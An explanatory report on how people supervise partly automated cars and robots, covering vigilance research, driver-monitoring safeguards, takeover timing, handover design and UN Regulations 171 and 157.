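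Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent this decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that similar instructions in an owner's manual may not work either.

People may detect fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from everything else, because they now need stronger evidence to respond, or because they have stopped watching for a while. The false alarm rate helps show which explanation is right. Suppose the evidence for a signal varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a real signal shifts that curve up by 2. Someone who responds whenever the evidence exceeds 1 catches 84 per cent of signals and gives false alarms on 16 per cent of other occasions.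 If they raise their threshold to 1.5, they catch only 69 per cent of signals, but their false alarms fall to 7 per cent. If their perception gets worse instead, and a signal shifts the curve by only 1.5, they again catch 69 per cent but still give false alarms 16 per cent of the time.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about how much of the decline comes from poorer perception. Many of their tasks are so easy that people rarely give false alarms. The false-alarm rate then has little room to fall, so a stricter threshold for responding can look like a loss of sensitivity.

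Researchers also disagree about why attention declines during monitoring. The traditional view, as Grier and colleagues (2003) describe it, was that monitoring is tedious but undemanding, so people become under-aroused. Later versions of this underload account add that bored people's minds wander. Grier and colleagues argue instead that sustained watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. The two accounts call for different remedies, since a bored driver might benefit from more to do, whereas an exhausted one needs a rest or an easier task. The 2025 history concludes that no single explanation will cover all the results and that several causes often operate together.

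### Watching a simulated car drive itself

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether the vigilance decrement also appears in drivers who supervise automation. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants sat in a simulated car that steered itself and kept its speed for 40 minutes. They had to press a button when a vehicle stopped at a junction stuck out dangerously into their lane, a hazard the automation could not detect. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that the 22 young adults detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly, and described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

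A second experiment, with 60 drivers, varied how demanding the task was. Vehicles appeared every two seconds for half the drivers and every four seconds for the rest. For some drivers the vehicles alternated between the left and right sides of the road, and for others the side was random. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent over the drive and was at best close to 88 per cent even in the first ten minutes.

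Drivers detected fewer hazards when the task was harder, and Greenlee and colleagues took this as evidence for overload, since a bored driver should have done better with more to do. That conclusion seems too strong, because a harder task lowers scores under almost any theory, and the analysis of detections found no significant difference between the groups in how performance declined over time. Even the easier version showed drivers 15 vehicles a minute, each visible in fog for about a third of a second, so the result is weak evidence about attention on an empty motorway. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* suggests that monotony and passive monitoring can also gradually reduce attention there.

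Part of the decline may have been a reasonable adjustment to rarer hazards. One vehicle in ten was dangerous during the practice drive, but only about one in nineteen during the main drive. Detections fell mainly between the first and second ten-minute periods, and false alarms fell too, as one would expect if participants had noticed the change. If so, the problem is worse for real drivers than the experiment suggests, because they may go months between hazards that their car can't handle, while these participants met one every 38 or 75 seconds.

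Attention would also decline somewhat in ordinary driving, so the comparison with manual driving matters. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) found that drivers' vigilance declined more during automated driving than during manual driving. *Mind the road*, a simulator study, found a weaker difference. Responses to hazards did not slow significantly overall, but they slowed slightly with partial automation and stayed about the same in manual driving.

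### Why better automation makes the job harder

A supervisor who rarely intervenes can lose skill as well as attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, argues that automation leaves operators with the tasks the designer could not automate and takes away the practice needed to do them. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, but one who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make it oscillate. The operator then can't easily tell whether something is wrong with the process or the last correction was a mistake. Operators take over mainly when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average despite being out of practice.

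A supervisor who takes over needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a phone to take over from an automated car has only a few seconds to get a feel for the traffic.

Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that when almost nothing happens on a display, even a motivated person can't keep watching it for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, as machine gates do for robots, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer makes them faster and from more information than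 a person can follow.

A good controller may also hide a developing fault. If a tyre slowly loses pressure, for instance, a lane-keeping system can add a little more steering each minute, so the driver sees a centred car until the system reaches its limit. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor their own unusual corrections. She also suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

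### Drivers who stop looking

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested supervision in a real car. Their 106 participants were Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel on a Swedish test track while the car followed another vehicle almost without error for half an hour, at up to 70 km/h.

In the first of three experiments, 30 participants received a brief instruction to supervise and no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. The longest look away lasted 39.6 seconds, while the driver gazed at the centre of the steering wheel. Another participant was asleep when a dummy car appeared in the lane, and the test car braked for it by itself.

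A half-hour track test is too short to show how drivers' behavior changes as they get used to a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, recorded volunteers over a longer period in a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that the volunteers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the system as at the beginning. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

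A later trial followed three groups with different versions of the software, and the pattern was less consistent. From the start, one group was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time it used Pilot Assist, and this didn't change, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes the immediate rise as unexpected. Growing familiarity can't explain it. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, so some of the distraction may have occurred on easy roads where they would have checked their phones anyway.

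Some owners describe much longer lapses. Interviewees in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* included a Tesla driver who looked away for 15 to 20 seconds to answer emails and another who reported driving 44 miles of freeway without looking up. The interviewees volunteered, so they aren't a random sample, but a designer couldn't plausibly rely on a late warning to cover lapses this long.

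### Drivers who look and still wait

In the second and third experiments by Victor and colleagues, most drivers watched the road, but many still crashed. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed a dummy car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. This time the test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Participants had been able to see the object briefly more than ten seconds earlier, before the lead vehicle hid it again.

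Sixteen of these drivers had read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their duty to supervise. The other 60 had attended a half-hour class, where videos explained that the system might not detect objects in the road. All of them received reminders if they looked away too much, and half of the trained group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Crashed |
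|---|---|---|
| Manual, reminders to look ahead | 16 | 5 |
| Class, reminders to look ahead | 30 | 7 |
| Class, reminders to look ahead and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object. In the group that had read the manual, all five who crashed had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. Drivers said afterwards that they had trusted the car to brake or steer, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. Three seconds is close to the average time people need to take back control even after an explicit request, so a driver who waited one second to see what the car would do had almost no margin left.

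In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) timed each reaction in the video of the same drivers. Those who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not change the timing. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car, and 95 per cent of them said they had expected it to act.

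However, the participants rated their trust after the event, when someone who had just driven into a rubbish bag had a reason to say that they trusted the car. Where drivers looked and what they expected were not completely separate either. In the trained group, six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. The hands-on and hands-free groups, with 30 drivers each, are also too small to settle much. The results are compatible with a hands-on rule that cuts the crash rate by 15 percentage points or raises it by almost 30. Some drivers may have been slow because they knew it was a test and that hitting a balloon wouldn't hurt them.

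Other evidence supports the distinction between seeing a hazard and acting on it. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, when the car was driving itself. Only one difference in when they first looked at a hazard was significant, and it may have been due to chance. An interviewee in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, by contrast, expected his car to drive at a woman he was watching at a crossing as he waited to turn right. When the light changed, the car turned towards her, and he was prepared.

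A camera could have shown that the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study were looking ahead, but not that they were waiting for the car to brake. Experiencing failures early might teach drivers to expect them, though one failure was not enough in this study. In the group of 16, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared, and six drivers let it. Nearly a third of the group then hit the bag. Staging more failures might correct drivers' expectations, but Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting the system, and drivers who don't trust a car's automation have little reason to use it.

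### Reminders, cameras and lockouts

Most safeguards address the first problem, failing to look.

| Safeguard | What it measures or does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-torque sensor | Measures twisting force on the wheel | A nudge every few seconds satisfies it, while a relaxed grip may not |
| Driver-facing camera | Tracks the head, the direction of gaze and eye closure | It can't tell what a driver who looks ahead is thinking, and strong sun can blind it |
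| Escalating warnings | Add sound, stronger messages or braking if the driver does not respond | Drivers learn the timing and respond just before the next stage |
| Lockout | Withdraws the assistance after repeated or ignored warnings | It acts only after the driver has been inattentive |
| Scheduled manual driving | Returns control to the driver at intervals | Each handover has risks of its own |

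IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the torque sensor's weakness on the road by having 14 people who had never used partial automation drive a 2020 Tesla for a month. At the time, the car's Autopilot system judged attention by the torque on the steering wheel, according to Quartz. The drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings in over 12,000 miles with the system, or about one every three miles, according to Fast Company Middle East. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly kept the warning from escalating.

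David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded from those three-second responses that drivers trained to treat a nudge as attention will give the system nudges, though a manufacturer could present the same responses as proof of attentive drivers. Many drivers had learned the interval between reminders and could use that time for something else. Some Tesla users also report the opposite sensor error, in which the car warns them to hold a wheel they are already holding. People who get these false alarms learn to associate the warning with the sensor rather than with the road.

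Tracking a driver's gaze works better, at least for keeping eyes on the road. In the experiments by Victor and colleagues, a researcher in the back seat watched video of the driver's face and applied the rules a camera system would use. In the second experiment, a single look away of more than 3.4 seconds triggered a message. Looking away for more than seven seconds, or closing the eyes for more than three, triggered a red icon and gentle braking. No driver who received these reminders looked away for more than eight seconds, whereas 11 of 30 drivers without them did. For the typical driver, the share of looks away that lasted more than two seconds was 7.0 per cent with reminders and 11.3 per cent without. The drivers who received reminders had also been given fuller instructions, so the reminders may not account for all of the improvement.

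Better attention did not prevent the crashes, but a camera can offer some further clues about which drivers are at risk. In an analysis described by Pipkorn and colleagues, the drivers who crashed were more likely to have looked at the road too little, responded slowly to reminders, or stared unusually fixedly ahead before the obstacle appeared. A system that scored drivers only on looking forward would rate those who stared as fully attentive.

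Manufacturers were slow to adopt strong safeguards. Motor1's *IIHS* reports that nearly all of the 14 partial automation systems IIHS rated in 2024 received a poor rating for driver monitoring and other safeguards. A lockout gives drivers a reason to respond that a chime does not, because they lose the automation if they ignore the warnings. But a lockout works only as well as the sensor that triggers it, and drivers in the Tesla study could avoid one with a timely nudge.

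Other designers try to keep the driver's mind occupied. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* tested messages during partly automated driving as a remedy for low stimulation. Such messages make sense if attention declines because the driver has too little to process, but they could make things worse if the cause is having too much.

Short breaks have better support, at least in the laboratory. In a 1958 experiment described in the 2025 history, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. Scheduled manual driving would apply the same idea to a car and preserve some of the skill that Bainbridge worried about. Five minutes of it after every half-hour of automation would take up a seventh of the journey. However, manual driving is not a rest, and a result from light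 flashes on a laboratory display may not carry over to a tired driver.

A more radical answer is to reverse the roles, with the person driving and the machine as the backup. *Adaptive automation* compared two arrangements in a simulator that tracked drivers' eyes. One returned the steering to drivers who looked away, to force their attention back to the road. The other let people steer and took over only while they were distracted. Given the evidence about vigilance, the second seems more promising because nobody has to watch a machine work.

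### UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171, in effect since September 2024, sets the rules for driver control assistance systems, which correspond to Level 2. The driver remains responsible throughout, and the system must monitor the driver's hands and gaze to check that they are engaged. If they are not, it must issue escalating warnings and, if the driver still does not respond, bring the car to a controlled stop. Manufacturers must also be able to withdraw the system from drivers who repeatedly fail to engage, and may not exaggerate what it can do.

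The earlier European rule, as Pipkorn and colleagues summarise it, covered only hands. It required a visual warning after the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 15 seconds and a sound after 30. Monitoring gaze is a clear improvement, because drivers easily satisfied a torque sensor. The ban on exaggeration at least addresses drivers' expectations, but a carefully worded description may not achieve much if 16 of 60 drivers still crashed after a half-hour class on the car's limits. Owners probably learn more about what to expect from a month of the car driving faultlessly than from any brochure.

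The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD Supervised under the regulation in April 2026. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported on 2 September that an EU-wide vote was expected in October. The Dutch regulator sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check how it judged whether ordinary drivers would supervise the system well enough. This is a serious problem because the approval depends on the driver as well as the software.

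### Whether supervised automation prevents crashes

Even if all of this is true, supervised automation might still save lives, because people also drive badly without it. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a US estimate that attributes 94 per cent of crashes to drivers, though this counts the last error before each crash and does not show that automation would have prevented the crash. A car that keeps its distance automatically while the driver checks a phone is probably safer than one that doesn't. The Tesla owner who answered emails at the wheel also said that he used to read an entire newspaper on his phone while driving a Honda Civic, so he would probably be inattentive without automation too.

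Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the driver must intervene to prevent a crash and how often the driver fails to do so. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish figure of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 126 million kilometres of motorway driving. If an assisted car would have such a crash every 6.3 million kilometres without intervention, and its driver misses 5 per cent of these situations, it has one severe crash per 126 million kilometres, the same as manual driving. If engineers make the car about three times as reliable, so that it needs intervention only every 20 million kilometres, but the driver relaxes and misses 28 per cent, it has a severe crash every 71 million kilometres. The driver's inattention then outweighs the gain in reliability. If the car needed intervention only every 50 million kilometres, it would be safer than manual driving even with the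 same inattention.

Those inputs are invented, apart from the Swedish figure and the 28 per cent from the test track, so only crash records can answer the question. The most useful comparisons so far use insurance claims and police reports. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, analysed such records for Nissan and BMW models. They found benefits from crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, but no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented further crashes. This doesn't show that partial automation causes crashes, and the systems studied were older and simpler than those on sale in 2026. Wang and Zhou say crash-record studies are only beginning to measure these effects.

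Simpler comparisons can mislead badly. Across all Swedish roads there is one severe crash per 39.1 million kilometres, so motorways are about three times as safe per kilometre as the average road. If people used a system only on motorways and it did nothing for safety, comparing it with driving in general would make it seem to cut severe crashes by two-thirds. Cars with partial automation are also newer and usually have automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not the car is steering itself. Their owners may differ from other drivers in age and income. They also tend to switch the system off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, so the hardest kilometres count as manual driving.

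A crash that began under automation can also be recorded as manual driving, because drivers often start to brake or steer before the system switches off. Rules that count the seconds before impact can prevent this, but researchers still need to know which software was running and on what kind of road. According to Popa, Tesla blacked out the software version, the operating area and the narrative in its reports to the US regulator on two fatal crashes.

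Severe crashes are also too rare for small studies to measure. At the Swedish rate, a billion kilometres of manual motorway driving would produce about eight. If an assisted fleet had four over the same distance, chance could easily explain the difference. Minor crashes are more common and easier to count, but a system that prevents many low-speed bumps could still fail in the rare high-speed situations that kill people. To show a benefit, a manufacturer would do best to compare cars of the same model on the same roads, with the feature available to only some drivers, and to publish the crashes that happened just after the driver took over.

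## What happens in the seconds after control changes hands

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate action, but by then the car may still be drifting out of its lane or closing on the vehicle ahead. Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, therefore distinguish a sufficient handover from a full one. A handover is sufficient once the driver is physically able to drive, and full once the driver also understands the situation and is fit to drive in it. Most experiments measure only the time to a sufficient handover.

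### Why touching the controls is not enough

A driver who has been reading needs to know what is around the car before choosing a manoeuvre. A look ahead may reveal a stopped lorry, but the driver must also check the mirror to see whether the next lane is free, and look for longer to judge how fast a car in that lane is approaching. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the driver's uncertainty about the surrounding traffic as a random error in estimated distance, which is larger for vehicles further away. The simulated driver also carries out each action a moment after choosing it, by which time the traffic has moved.

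The driver's hands and feet also have to match what the car is doing. In a bend, the system holds the steering wheel at an angle against a force that pushes it back towards straight ahead. If the system lets go at 120 km/h in a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, and the wheel straightens at once, the car will be 0.6 metres off its path after one second and 2.2 metres off after two. The driver's foot is usually off the accelerator while the system holds the speed, so the car starts to slow when the system lets go. A driver feeling for the right pressure may press too hard, or occasionally press the wrong pedal.

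Drivers can easily overcorrect because turning the wheel changes the car's direction before it changes the car's position in the lane. Suppose a car at 120 km/h is half a metre right of centre, and the driver points it one degree to the left. It moves sideways at about 0.6 metres a second and reaches the centre in less than a second. If the driver waits until then and takes another half-second to straighten the car, it ends up 0.3 metres too far left and needs a second correction. Practised drivers straighten early without thinking, but this is harder for someone who has just looked up.

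Sun and colleagues note from earlier research that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are weak evidence of a safe takeover. They instead tried to infer the driver's state from the first steering and pedal movements. In a test with 41 people, a model that kept updating its estimate of the driver detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions with fixed estimates.

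### Distraction and the quality of a takeover

The clearest evidence that drivers can be physically ready to take over before they are mentally ready comes from a simulator study at the carmaker Daimler. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, sorted 89 drivers by how they divided their glances between the road and another task. Drivers with the riskiest glance patterns were physically ready to intervene as soon as everyone else, but they reacted later in an emergency and more often did the wrong thing.

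Their next study, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), measured how well people drove after taking over. It compared drivers who were writing an email, reading the news or watching a video with 11 drivers who had nothing else to do. In the main test, the lane markings faded in a bend and the system gave the driver four seconds to take over. When the system switched off, a gust of wind pushed the car to the left for ten seconds.

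Drivers got their hands to the wheel in about 1.5 seconds, with no significant difference between the groups. But over the next ten seconds, drivers without a task were on average 20 centimetres from the lane centre, compared with 28 for those who had been reading and 29 for those who had been watching a video. Late reactions may explain part of the video group's result, since 56 per cent of that group let the four seconds run out, compared with 36 per cent of drivers without a task. They can't explain the readers' result, because only 32 per cent of readers let the time run out.

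Drivers rated writing email the most distracting task and watching video the least, yet the email writers did not perform significantly worse than the drivers without a task. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that people judge their own distraction badly, or that writing keeps them more alert than watching. The comparison group had only 11 drivers, so the study could also have missed a small or moderate effect. Nobody crashed, and an extra eight or nine centimetres would not normally take a car out of its lane. The result matters more as a warning about measurement, because researchers who recorded only hands-on time would have rated all four groups the same.

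Pulver, Tilbury and colleagues also found that drivers felt less ready and performed worse when their mental load was high. In their simulator study, 80 people each took over eight times.

The effect of distraction also depends on the manoeuvre. In *Why is steering not the same as braking?*, 95 drivers read or proofread a text before an urgent takeover. Proofreading, the more demanding task, made them slower and less accurate when they had to steer, but hardly affected their braking. Zeeb and colleagues think that absorbed drivers may brake spontaneously to gain time. This favours handovers that drivers can handle by slowing down over those that require an immediate lane change.

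### How long steering and gaze take to settle

A driver's steering may take more than half a minute to settle. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed how 37 people drove on a simulated motorway with gentle curves. On one drive, the automation repeatedly ran for six minutes and then switched off for one. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

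For about ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. The corrections and the car's movement within its lane then increased sharply, and both settled after 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers' gaze was fairly steady after scheduled switch-offs, but stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds when the system had switched off because they were looking elsewhere.

Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect the change. This is plausible, but the two drives differed in more than predictability, since the second handed over control when drivers were least attentive. The 40-second figure also needs careful interpretation, because drivers had no emergency to deal with during that minute and the study included no drive under continuous manual control to show how much the same people normally weave.

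Many drivers first respond to an urgent request within two or three seconds, for example by braking for an obstacle, but they can still be steering unevenly half a minute later. Designers could allow for this longer period when a handover is planned. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds, so if the request comes one kilometre before a motorway exit, the driver may still be steering unevenly when the car reaches it.

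### Takeovers on real roads

ADAS-TO, Wang and Zhou's collection of takeovers on real roads, shows how the gap to the vehicle ahead changes when a supervising driver takes over. Its 16,446 clips, from 99 car models, each cover the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after the system disengages. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers for a planned turn, lane change or stop at a traffic light, and reviewers checked the remaining 6,206 by hand.

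The 65.6 per cent of drivers who braked or steered before the system disengaged typically did so only a fraction of a second earlier. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5 per cent of these cases, the minimum time-to-collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

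When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. This figure comes from an averaged curve, so it isn't a reaction time. In the 2,031 cases where the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, it took an estimated median of 2.1 seconds for the car to stop closing or for time-to-collision to return to its earlier level. That estimate is uncertain because in 772 cases the recording lost track of the vehicle ahead before either happened, and Wang and Zhou had to assume that those cases would have resolved like the others.

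On average, drivers' braking rose and fell quickly, but their steering activity stayed high for several seconds. This fits the slow settling that Merat and colleagues saw in the simulator, although the two studies measured different things.

Reviewers also examined 749 takeovers that stood out for small safety margins, unusual vehicle motion or a strong driver response. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 40 per cent of those the time-to-collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In 97 of the 323, the logged data omitted the vehicle visible on video, showed it late or did not match the video. Some of these drivers may have reacted to something their car had not properly detected, but the logs can't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or the recording was at fault.

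These figures may not apply to other drivers because of how the clips were collected. The clips come from devices running openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that either controlled the car or logged data while the manufacturer's system was in control. Wang and Zhou's team recorded some drives around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed others. People who install such devices and share their data probably know more than most owners about the limits of driver assistance, so their takeovers may be better than average.

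The clips show the road but not the driver, so we can't tell who was looking at a phone. They also provide little evidence about Level 3, where the person taking over may not have been watching the road. Because the collection contains only takeovers, we can't use it to calculate how often people need to take over per kilometre.

### A takeover second by second

Time-to-collision can fall during a takeover that prevents a crash, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean the driver made things worse. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h behind one doing a steady 72 km/h, and its assistance system is not slowing it down. The system disengages when the gap is 50 metres, and the driver immediately starts braking. The deceleration rises evenly to 4 metres per second squared over two seconds, then stays there.

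| Time from disengagement (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Time-to-collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9.8 | 45.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 9.0 | 40.3 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 7.8 | 36.1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.0 | 32.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 28.7 | 14.3 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 28.2 | No longer closing |

Time-to-collision is lowest about one second after disengagement, and the gap to the vehicle ahead keeps shrinking for another two and a half seconds. This case would count among the 78.5 per cent in ADAS-TO that got worse after the takeover. But without braking, the car would have hit the vehicle ahead five seconds after disengagement.

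Drivers often take over because the gap is already closing. At a constant closing speed, time-to-collision falls by one second every second until someone brakes, so a lower value after the takeover is not evidence that the takeover caused the danger. To show that it did, researchers would need to know what the assistance system would have done if it had stayed on, which Wang and Zhou say their data can't establish.

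Delay still matters. If the driver brakes the same way but starts one second later, the lowest time-to-collision falls from 4.5 seconds to 3.3, and the smallest gap falls from 28 metres to 18.

Wang and Zhou also derive the point at which time-to-collision starts to recover. With closing speed c and gap s, the car must slow relative to the vehicle ahead by more than

c² / s

In the example, the driver would have to brake at 2 metres per second squared at the moment of disengagement to stop time-to-collision from falling. This rate is c² / s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. Steady braking at half that rate, c² / 2s, would be just enough to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead kept its speed. Time-to-collision can therefore keep falling for a while even though the driver is braking hard enough. An emergency system that treated every fall as a failure would interfere with many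 drivers who were coping.

### Abrupt release, blending and emergency braking

The simplest way to pass control is to release it all at once, and Wintersberger and colleagues note that most studies have done so. It leaves no doubt about who is driving, and the car responds to the wheel as usual. But it can remove help the driver has not yet replaced. If the system is braking at 3 metres per second squared and a light touch on the pedal switches it off, the driver might brake at only 1 metre per second squared. A designer could avoid this by applying the stronger braking command until the driver has clearly taken over.

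Gradual blending combines the two steering commands during the change:

steering = α × driver's command + (1 − α) × system's command

The driver's share of the steering command, α, rises from 0 to 1 over a few seconds. This prevents the wheel from springing back in a bend, but it relies on the system's command still being roughly right. If the driver steers 4 degrees to the left while the system wrongly steers 2 degrees to the right, the combined command halfway through the change is only 1 degree to the left. The driver would have to steer 10 degrees to get 4, and would be turning much too sharply once the system's share had gone.

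Blending therefore suits a planned handover, where the system still works, better than one that happens because the policy has left its training coverage. Limited evidence supports this. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) tested shared control with 32 drivers in a simulator. It improved safety overall, but when another vehicle braked suddenly, it widened the differences between drivers, mainly because some found it mentally demanding. Zhou and colleagues suggest training people to use it, but that may not help much if an owner needs the skill only once or twice a year.

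Emergency braking can stay on whichever way the steering changes hands. Some cars already add to the driver's braking when it is too weak to avoid a collision. Wang and Zhou argue that the system should assess the need for this support throughout the seconds after disengagement. To do so, it would have to predict the car's motion from the gap to the vehicle ahead, that vehicle's movement and the braking already under way. The average low point at 1.2 seconds would be a poor trigger because individual cases vary widely.

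Even gentle braking before the driver acts can give them useful time. In the 2015 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, an SUV moved aside to reveal a broken-down vehicle four to five seconds ahead. The automated car began to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared as it issued its takeover request, which extended the time before a collision to between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds. If the driver had done nothing, the braking would also, by simple arithmetic, have cut the impact speed from 120 km/h to between 60 and 76 km/h. Braking like this adds a risk when another vehicle is following closely.

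### Matching an operator's controls to a robot

In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns with the front wheels while the system steers, so it is already at the right angle when the driver takes hold. A sensor glove for controlling a robot hand does not move the operator's hand to match the robot's, so the robot may be gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open. If control switches directly to the operator, the robot copies the open hand and drops the drill.

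In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured these jumps on a robot with two arms and two 21-jointed hands. With direct switching, the robot often dropped what it was holding or loosened its grip on a drill's trigger. Their alternative copies only the operator's fingertip movements after the takeover. It reduced the average jump by 99.8 per cent in a task that involved holding a bread clip.

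*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) gives a simple version of the same idea:

robot's command = robot's pose at takeover + (operator's pose now − operator's pose at takeover)

If a robot finger is bent by 60 degrees and the operator's by 10, direct switching sends the robot finger to 10 degrees. With the formula, the first command is 60 + (10 − 10), so the finger stays at 60. When the operator bends their finger to 15 degrees, the robot's moves to 65. In Li and colleagues' tests, a mapping this simple reduced the jump on the bread-clip task by about 86 per cent. Their own version also limits sudden changes and keeps the thumb and fingers properly opposed.

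After such a takeover, the operator's hand and the robot's remain in different poses, which can make precise work harder. Li and colleagues tested this separately, with the operator already in control. With the new method, operators picking up small parts needed one retry in ten trials, compared with eight under direct control. But they pressed the drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten under direct control. Both results come from just two operators.

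Another solution is to match the poses before the switch. *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) describes a system that compares the operator's pose with the robot's and hands over control only when both the arm and hand poses are close enough. In Wu, Shentu and colleagues' *RoboCopilot* (2025), the operator holds a pair of motorised arms that copy the robot's movements while the policy is running, so the arms are already in the right position when the operator takes over. They also let the operator feel some of the force on the robot. This is the closest equivalent to a car's steering wheel, but it needs special hardware.

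People can have their hands in the right place before they are ready to take control, as drivers do when they have just looked up from a video. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy pauses while an operator in a virtual-reality headset lines up their body and hands with the robot's. A filter then smooths out any remaining difference. Even so, skilled operators often hesitated after taking over, pulled a hand back or took time to get used to the robot's position.

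## What the system should do when nobody takes over in time

A driver who is asleep, ill or absorbed in a film may never respond to a takeover request, and a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to ask. In either case, the car depends on a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. Stopping can itself cause a crash. A driverless car may also need help afterwards from a remote assistant, who may be busy, out of reach or wrong.

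### UN Regulation 157 second by second

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a car must do when its driver doesn't take over in time. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes by themselves during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

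The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough that it can stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For unexpected events, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

The table describes a hypothetical car travelling at 130 km/h whose driver never responds. The car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's usual upper limit for this manoeuvre.

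| Time since the demand (s) | What the car does | Distance covered (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, and shuts off films and other activities on its own screens | 0 |
| 4 at the latest | Intensifies the warning and includes one the driver can feel | 144 |
| 10 at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights | 361 |
| 19 | Comes to a standstill | 524 |

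On these assumptions, the car must issue its demand at least 524 metres before a motorway exit, or at least 201 metres before it if the car is travelling at 60 km/h.

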